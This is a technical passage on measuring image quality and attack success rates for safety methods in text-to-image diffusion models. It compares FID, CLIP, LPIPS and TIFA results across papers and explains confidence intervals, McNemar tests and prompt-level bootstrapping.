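Inception takes images of 299 × 299 pixels, so a program has to shrink the 512 × 512 images from Stable Diffusion v1.4, and the shrinking method affects the result. For example, if a row of four pixels has brightness 0, 100, 0 and 100, keeping every second pixel gives 0 and 0, which is black, while averaging neighboring pairs gives 50 and 50, which is gray. Fine textures such as grass or hair can change in the same way, which changes the features Inception computes from the image.

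COCO photographs also vary in shape, so researchers have to decide whether to crop or stretch them. File format can matter too, because JPEG compression leaves small distortions that PNG files do not have. A difference between methods could come from these choices if researchers resized or saved the images differently.

Kim and colleagues and *Decoupled Safety Control* both used the public program pytorch-fid, which removes one source of disagreement. They also used the same version of CLIP, ViT-B/32. For the unmodified model, Yousaf and colleagues report a CLIP score of 26.5, while Kim and colleagues report 31.38. A different CLIP network or different captions could explain most of that gap, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

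### Two different FIDs for SLD

Results can differ even when sample sizes are equal. Kim et al. and Park et al. both computed FID from 10,000 COCO images, with the same base model, sampler and number of steps. The table's first column comes from Kim et al., except for the two SGF scores, which come from *Decoupled Safety Control*.

| Method | FID, Kim and colleagues or *Decoupled Safety Control* | FID, Park and colleagues |
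|---|---|---|
| None | 25.04 | 24.53 |
| SLD | 36.47 | 28.93 |
| SLD + Safe Denoiser | 36.59 | 26.91 |
| SLD + SGF | 36.83 | 36.41 |
| SAFREE | 25.29 | 26.44 |
| SAFREE + Safe Denoiser | 22.55 | 23.83 |
| SAFREE + SGF | 23.73 | 26.85 |

SLD raised FID by 11.43 points in one test and by 4.40 in the other. The unmodified models' FID scores differ by only 0.51, so mismatched reference photographs or resizing probably did not cause the gap. Kim and colleagues probably ran a stronger SLD configuration, as their safety scores also suggest. But even the max configuration raised FID by only 4.33 points in Schramowski and colleagues' own test, so the configuration alone probably does not explain a rise of 11.43. The rest is unexplained, though a different guidance scale is one possibility.

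The effect of adding SGF to SLD is just as uncertain. SGF raised FID by 0.36 points in the first column and by 7.48 in the second, although the combined scores are nearly equal. The results in *Decoupled Safety Control* suggest that SGF does almost no further damage to SLD's images, while Park and colleagues' results suggest serious damage.

### Real photographs or the unmodified model's images

FID measures realism when the reference images are COCO photographs, and how much the safety method changed the model's output when they come from the unmodified model. One score can fall while the other rises, since a method may make images more like photographs but less like the unmodified model's output.

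Lee and colleagues give a reason to care about change. They treat the unmodified model as the standard to preserve and prove that, for any prompt $c$,

$$u(G \mid c) \ge u(G^* \mid c) - \text{TV}$$

where $u$ is the average unsafety score from 0 to 1, $G$ is the system with the safeguard and $G^*$ is the unmodified model. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two systems give to any set of images. If a prompt has an average score of 0.8 and the goal is 0.1, the distribution of images has to move by at least 0.7. If the score is already 0.02, no change is necessary. Any change to pictures from harmless captions is therefore a cost that safety does not require.

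The VESFlow comparison measured both properties on the 8-step FLUX model. LPIPS is a distance between two pictures based on a neural network's features, with 0 for identical pictures. The researchers computed it between each method's images and the unmodified model's for 100 COCO captions.

| Method | FID, 1,000 captions | LPIPS from the unmodified model's images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.31 | 0 |
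| ESD | 58.96 | 0.535 |
| UCE | 60.80 | 0.193 |
| DVE | 61.15 | 0.279 |
| EraseAnything | 61.44 | 0.076 |
| VESFlow | 62.07 | 0.002 |
| SGF | 62.22 | 0.341 |
| STG | 62.29 | 0.126 |

ESD has the best FID and changed the pictures most. SGF's FID is almost the same as the unmodified model's, but SGF changed the pictures more than any method except ESD. The LPIPS column is more informative for a company that wants its product to keep behaving as customers expect.

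Seeds matter when the unmodified model supplies the reference images. A method that changes nothing has an FID of exactly 0 if both runs share captions and seeds, but a positive FID if the seeds differ, because the pictures then differ at random. A second run of the unmodified model with new seeds shows how large an FID random variation alone can produce.

VESFlow's very low LPIPS comes mostly from its filter for harmless prompts. Without the filter, its FID was 63.63 instead of 62.07, and its CLIP score was 0.257 instead of 0.260. A test on everyday captions is therefore weak evidence of how such a method affects images from harmless prompts that its filter misclassifies as risky.

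Harmless prompts about surgery, boxing or war history are a harder test than COCO captions, which mostly describe everyday scenes. Park and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate unsafe terms from ordinary ones in Stable Diffusion v1.4's text encoder. It wrongly flagged 27.0 percent of harmless terms from subjects like these, which are close to unsafe ones, compared with 3.4 percent of other harmless terms. A quality test should therefore add captions from these subjects and report their scores separately.

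### When a safeguard beats the unmodified model

SAFREE with Safe Denoiser had an FID of 22.55 in Kim and colleagues' test, better than the unmodified model's 25.04. Park and colleagues also found a better FID with STG, 21.74 against the unmodified model's 24.53. It seems odd that a safety method could improve images it was meant to leave unchanged.

Kim and colleagues attribute their result to diversity. A high guidance scale makes images more alike, and Safe Denoiser restores some of the lost variety by relying less on the text. In the one-feature formula, if the photographs have a standard deviation of 2 and the model's images have a standard deviation of 1, the difference adds 1 to FID. If a safeguard raises the model's standard deviation to 1.5, the difference adds only 0.25, without any single image having improved.

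The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Kim and colleagues say they observed more variety among images from the same prompt, but they report no measurement of it for COCO. They did measure recall, which is how much of the real images' variety a model covers, in their Chihuahua test, which used a different model and task. Safe Denoiser lowered recall there from 0.63 to 0.58. Adding Safe Denoiser to SLD also did not improve FID.

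The gain does not seem to make pictures more attractive. Kim and colleagues scored images for 475 long I2P prompts with a program that predicts how much people will like a picture. The average was 5.97 for the unmodified model and 5.94 for SAFREE with Safe Denoiser. They also acknowledge that small improvements in FID may not be visible.

Running the unmodified model at a lower guidance scale would show whether its FID also falls to about 22.5. If it does, users could get the same benefit without the safeguard. Computing recall on the COCO images would test the diversity explanation directly.

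### Refused and rewritten prompts

Some safety systems refuse a prompt instead of changing the picture. If researchers score such a system only on the prompts it accepted, they compare it with the others on an easier or harder set of captions.

Suppose the unmodified model has an average CLIP score of 31.0 over 1,000 captions, and 27.0 over 100 of them. A safeguard refuses those 100 and leaves the pictures for the other 900 unchanged. The average over those 900 is 31.4, so the safeguard appears to improve the match between pictures and captions.

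FID can move the other way, because if the safeguard refuses every beach caption, the reference set still includes beach photographs but the generated set has none. The smaller sample also increases FID's bias.

Lee and colleagues' results for GuardT2I, which checks prompts before generation, fit this pattern. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, its CLIP score was 33.20, close to the unmodified model's 33.42, but its FID was 38.71, compared with 32.34 for the unmodified model. They found similar gaps on two other base models. Scoring only the accepted captions could produce such results, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm that this happened.

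To compare picture quality, researchers can score all methods and the unmodified model on the captions that every system accepted, and report each system's refusal rate beside the scores. Someone choosing a complete system also needs a score that counts refusals as failures. FID is a poor choice for this because it would count the blank placeholder for a refused image as a strange picture, and the placeholder's color would affect the result. If researchers instead check whether each requested object appears, they can mark every answer for a refused caption as wrong.

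SPOT, a safeguard that rewrites prompts, always produces an image to score. It uses a language model to write safer versions of a risky prompt, generates an image and checks it with another model. If the image fails the check, SPOT tries again up to a fixed limit, then returns the last image even if it failed.

When a safety method rewrites a prompt, researchers should compare the resulting picture with the user's original caption. If a system changes "a butcher cutting meat" to "a cook slicing vegetables", the picture may match the new prompt but not show what the user asked for.

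### Wrong counts and colors

A realistic picture can match the general subject of its caption but show two dogs instead of three. Yousaf and colleagues tested for such errors with TIFA, which uses questions about an image to check whether it contains the objects, attributes, counts and relationships in the caption. They ran all methods with identical settings.

They looked closely at DES, a safety method that retrains the text encoder, and introduced SAGE, which adds two training terms to DES.

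| Model | FID | CLIP score | TIFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 17.23 | 26.5 | 76.3 |
| DES | 16.23 | 25.5 | 71.6 |
| SAGE | – | 26.4 | 75.4 |

DES improved the model's FID but lowered its TIFA score by 6.2 percent overall and by 13.0 percent on prompts about food. Adv-Unlearn, which also retrains the text encoder, had a TIFA score of only 63.1.

CLIP score reflected some of the damage, falling by a full point for DES. But it is unreliable on details. Yousaf and colleagues show individual cases where it was higher for a picture with the wrong number or color of vases than for the correct one.

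They trace the errors to the text encoder. For $B$ harmless prompts with embeddings $z_i$ and an average embedding $\bar z$, they define the spread as

$$S = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \|z_i - \bar z\|^2$$

DES reduced the spread to 80 percent of its original value, and Adv-Unlearn to 72 percent. If the embeddings of "two dogs" and "three dogs" move closer together, the image network has less information to tell them apart. Within DES, prompt categories with a smaller remaining spread also lost more on TIFA (correlation −0.86).

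SAGE gives stronger evidence than the correlation because it changes the suspected cause. It adds one term that penalizes a loss of spread and another that keeps similar prompts similar to each other. With both terms, the TIFA score recovered most of what it had lost under DES. This supports the explanation but does not show which term caused the recovery.

The explanation applies to methods that retrain the text encoder. SLD and ESD leave the encoder unchanged, so any errors they cause in counts or colors must come from elsewhere. TIFA can still measure those errors if every method generates images from the same prompts and the same model answers the same questions about those images.

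## Telling a real difference from chance

Even when two safety methods run under identical settings, one can score better by luck. Different prompts of the same kind, or different seeds, would slightly change both methods' attack success rates (ASRs). With 79 prompts and one image per prompt, each successful attack adds 0.013 to the ASR.

### Four unsafe images against two

On Ring-A-Bell, *Decoupled Safety Control* reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.051 for SAFREE + SGF and 0.025 for SAFREE + DSC. These rates correspond to four and two unsafe images, so the apparent halving is a difference of only two images.

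A 95 percent confidence interval is a range from a procedure that should capture the true rate in 95 percent of repeated tests. The textbook version is $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/N}$, where $\hat p$ is the measured ASR and $N$ is the number of prompts. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which makes averages of large samples roughly normal. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of language models and found that with 100 questions these intervals captured the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which with $z = 1.96$ is

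$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2N} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N} + \frac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{N}}$$

| Unsafe images out of 79 | ASR | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (SAFREE + SGF) | 0.051 | 0.002 to 0.099 | 0.020 to 0.123 |
| 2 (SAFREE + DSC) | 0.025 | −0.009 to 0.060 | 0.007 to 0.088 |
| 0 (invented) | 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0.046 |

The textbook interval for DSC includes negative rates, which are impossible, and the same formula would imply that a method with no unsafe images is perfectly safe. The two Wilson intervals overlap heavily. A Bayesian calculation that starts with all unsafe rates equally likely gives a 78 percent probability that DSC is safer, which is weak evidence.

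The number of prompts needed to separate two true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ is roughly

$$N \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

If the two methods' true rates were 4/79 and 2/79, each method would need its own sample of about 890 prompts to give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The full Ring-A-Bell nudity set has only 285. Larger differences take far fewer prompts, and about 46 per method would be enough to separate the same two methods' rates on MMA-Diffusion, 0.423 and 0.167.

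Small samples also limit tests of a method's components. Park and colleagues tested versions of CALM on three random samples of 30 prompts. Without its correction to the text embedding, the average ASR rose from 0.067 to 0.289 (from 6 to 26 unsafe images out of 90). Without its correction during denoising, the average rose only to 0.100 (9 images). The first result is strong evidence that the text-embedding correction helps, but the second increase could easily be chance.

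### Counting the prompts on which two methods disagree

If evaluators test both methods with the same prompts and matched seeds, they can compare the results prompt by prompt. A prompt that is hard for both methods then no longer adds noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that paired comparison can sometimes detect differences several times smaller than unpaired comparison can.

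McNemar's test does this for yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose two methods each generate one image for the same 100 prompts:

| | Method B unsafe | Method B safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A unsafe | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Method A safe | 2 | 68 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The 86 prompts on which the methods agree do not help decide which is safer. If the methods were equally safe, the other 14 would split like coin tosses. With $b$ prompts unsafe only for A and $c$ unsafe only for B, the test statistic is

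$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(12-2)^2}{14} = 7.1$$

The p-value is the probability of the disagreements splitting at least this unevenly if the methods were equally safe. For fewer than 20 disagreements, *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* replaces the $\chi^2$ approximation with the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided coin-toss probability. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) found in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* that the mid-p version performs well, while the exact test is too cautious.

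Here the mid-p value is 0.007. Treating the methods as two separate samples would give 0.10, so pairing turns an unclear result into a fairly strong one. The gain depends on the overlap. If the disagreements had split 20 to 10, both ASRs would be unchanged but the p-value would be 0.07.

Papers rarely publish the number of prompts on which two methods disagree, but readers can work out its range from each method's total of unsafe images. If one method produces four unsafe images and the other produces two, they disagree on at least two prompts and at most six. The table applies this reasoning to results from earlier sections, assuming one image per prompt.

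| Comparison | Unsafe images | Lowest possible p-value | Highest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFREE + SGF and SAFREE + DSC, Ring-A-Bell | 4 and 2 of 79 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| SLD + SGF and SAFREE + SGF, UnlearnDiff, *Decoupled Safety Control* | 41 and 19 of 116 | below 0.001 | 0.005 |
| SLD + SGF and SAFREE + SGF, UnlearnDiff, Park and colleagues | 24 and 30 of 116 | 0.016 | 0.41 |

DSC's lead on Ring-A-Bell would not be convincing however much the two methods' results overlapped. The two papers rank the methods in opposite orders on UnlearnDiff, and only the ranking in *Decoupled Safety Control* is clearly more than chance. Park and colleagues' ranking would reach the usual 0.05 significance level only if the two methods gave different results on eight prompts or fewer, which is unlikely because they change images in such different ways.

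### Do the two papers' SLD + SGF scores differ by more than chance?

The same two papers report ASRs of 0.353 and 0.207 for SLD + SGF on UnlearnDiff, or 41 and 24 unsafe images. We can test the gap by assuming that both groups generated one image for each of the same 116 prompts, that the detector worked the same way, and that the random noise in the two runs was unrelated.

The scores differ by 0.147. Treating them as separate samples gives a standard confidence interval of 0.033 to 0.261 and a p-value of 0.013. Pairing them by prompt would give a p-value of at most 0.035, regardless of the overlap. The difference is therefore larger than sampling error would usually produce.

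However, this gap attracted attention because it was large, and the earlier table compared 18 pairs of scores. A simple correction for picking one of them multiplies the p-value by 18, which gives 0.23. But on MMA-Diffusion, with 1,000 prompts, the two papers' scores are about six standard errors apart for SLD + SGF (0.297 and 0.425) and about seven for SAFREE + SGF (0.423 and 0.581). Chance cannot reasonably explain gaps this large, which supports the earlier explanation that the groups set up SGF differently.

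### Several images of one prompt are not independent

Five images for each of 1,000 prompts make 5,000 images, but they contain less information than 5,000 images from different prompts, because some prompts nearly always produce nudity and others almost never do. If all five images from a prompt always got the same verdict, the other four would add no information beyond the first.

Ziv and Sharif's results show how strong this effect can be. NudeNet flagged 24 percent of the images from the unmodified SD3.5 Large. If each image independently had a 24 percent chance of being unsafe, about 75 percent of prompts would have at least one unsafe image among five. The actual share was 52 percent, so the unsafe images came from fewer prompts than independence would predict.

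With $m$ images per prompt and a correlation of $\rho$ between images of the same prompt, the variance of the ASR is $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times what it would be if the images were independent. If the prompts' unsafe probabilities follow a beta distribution, a common choice for rates, the two percentages imply a $\rho$ of about 0.36. The 5,000 images then give about as much precision as 2,100 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 1.2 to 1.9 percentage points.

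Resampling whole prompts, called a prompt-level or cluster bootstrap, accounts for this without estimating $\rho$:

1. Draw 1,000 prompts at random from the 1,000 in the test, allowing repeats.
2. Take all images of each drawn prompt, for both methods.
3. Compute both ASRs and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, and use the middle 95 percent of the differences as the interval.

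Resampling single images instead would break up the groups and usually make the interval too narrow. *Decoupled Safety Control* uses the prompt-level version for MMA-Diffusion:

| Safeguard | ASR with SGF | ASR with DSC | Paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLD | 0.297 (0.269 to 0.326) | 0.169 (0.147 to 0.192) | −0.128 (−0.156 to −0.101) |
| SAFREE | 0.423 (0.392 to 0.454) | 0.167 (0.145 to 0.190) | −0.256 (−0.288 to −0.224) |

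Both differences are far from zero, so the choice of prompts is very unlikely to explain DSC's lead. Grouping images by prompt had no effect because this test had only one image per prompt, but pairing made the interval for the SAFREE difference about a sixth narrower than it would be for separate samples. The interval's width implies that the methods disagreed on roughly 330 prompts, with only the SGF image unsafe on about 290 and only the DSC image unsafe on about 40.

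Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow on small test sets, and that for small sets of grouped questions, only a Bayesian model of the groups gave intervals that contained the true rate often enough. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting the number of questions, the standard error and the number of groups with every score. For an image test, these are the number of images, the standard error of the ASR and the number of prompts.

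### Counting a prompt as unsafe if any of five images is

Ziv and Sharif introduced their any-of-five measure (the "@5" scores in earlier tables) partly because few-step models may produce less varied images and partly because a determined user can keep trying. If each attempt at prompt $i$ independently produces an unsafe image with probability $p_i$, the prompt counts as unsafe with probability $1 - (1-p_i)^5$.

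Ranking methods by their any-of-five rate, the share of prompts on which at least one of five images fails, can reverse their order. Suppose method A always fails on 20 percent of prompts and never on the rest, while method B fails 10 percent of the time on every prompt. A has the worse average failure rate, 0.20 against 0.10, but the better any-of-five rate, 0.20 against $1 - 0.9^5 = 0.41$.

SD-Checker's results for FLUX SCFM show such a reversal:

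| Method | Average unsafe rate | Any-of-five rate |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.4626 | 0.7400 |
| DICE | 0.4220 | 0.7590 |

ESD produced 2,313 unsafe images across 740 prompts, or 3.1 per affected prompt. DICE produced fewer unsafe images (2,110) but across more prompts (759), or 2.8 per affected prompt.

The any-of-five measure gives one yes-or-no result per prompt, so McNemar's test applies. ESD's 19-prompt lead would reach the 0.05 level only if the methods disagreed on fewer than about 95 of the 1,000 prompts, so it may be due to chance. DICE's lead in the average rate is stronger evidence of a real difference, at about 2.5 standard errors under the beta assumption used above.

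The average rate is more relevant for a service that shows one image per request, and the any-of-five rate for one where users can retry freely or see several images at once. The number of images has to be the same for every method, because more attempts give more chances to fail.

### Variation that resampling prompts misses

**Generation runs.** Resampling prompts reuses the same images, so it does not measure how much results on a fixed set of prompts would vary with new seeds. Kil and colleagues ran their nudity tests three times. On Ring-A-Bell, a vision-language model rated an average of 84.8 percent of SAFREE's images as safe or partly safe, 86.6 percent for SAFREE + SGF and 95.1 percent for EBSG. The standard deviations between runs were 2.8, 2.5 and 2.0 points. Adding SGF to SAFREE raised the average by 1.8 points, which is less than the difference's standard error of about 2.2 points.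 EBSG's 8.5-point lead over SAFREE + SGF is more than four times its standard error.

Quality scores also vary with the random seed. *Shiva-DiT* (2026), which introduces a way to speed up image models, generated images for the same prompts with five seeds. For a given configuration, the standard deviation of FID across seeds was between 0.07 and 0.27. One version of the method beat the reference model at every seed, by 0.74 to 1.36 points, so a lucky seed is unlikely to explain the difference.

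A safety method can also change how much results vary. *SHIFT* (2026) removes concepts by steering a model's internal activations. Over nine seeds, the CLIP score for the cartoon character Snoopy had a standard deviation of 0.24 on the original model and 1.52 after erasure. Researchers should therefore measure this variation for each method instead of assuming it is the same as the original model's.

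Erasure by fine-tuning adds another source of variation, because training the same method again gives different weights. *The Seriality Gap in Video Diffusion Models* (2026) attributes such differences to the starting weights, the order of the training data and the random noise used in training. It reports three training runs per model, with larger gaps between models than between runs. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) reports little variation over three runs of a method that makes language models forget information, but this may not carry over to image models.

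Suppose the ASRs of ESD and a rival each vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.03. With one training run per method, the difference between them has a standard error of at least 0.042, so a gap below about 0.08 could be due to chance, even with a million test prompts. UCE avoids this problem because its formula always gives the same weights for the same inputs. Ziv and Sharif report one score per trained model, but DICE trains in about five minutes on one H100, so four more runs would take about 20 minutes.

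**Choosing the best of many settings.** Suppose 20 settings of a method all have a true ASR of 0.10. On 79 prompts, each produces 7.9 unsafe images on average. If their results were independent, the best of the 20 would produce about 3.4 on average, for an apparent ASR of 0.043. An ordinary confidence interval around that score would not account for the selection. In practice, the settings tend to fail on the same prompts, so the best score is usually less biased than this, but removing the bias requires testing the chosen setting on new prompts.

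Kil and colleagues also tested EBSG with one configuration for all seven I2P categories. With it, 66.0 percent of images were safe or partly safe, compared with 73.6 percent when each category was tuned separately. If they chose the separate settings using the test prompts, part of the 7.6-point gain could come from picking settings that happened to suit those prompts. Testing the same settings on a fresh sample of I2P prompts would show how much of the gain remains.
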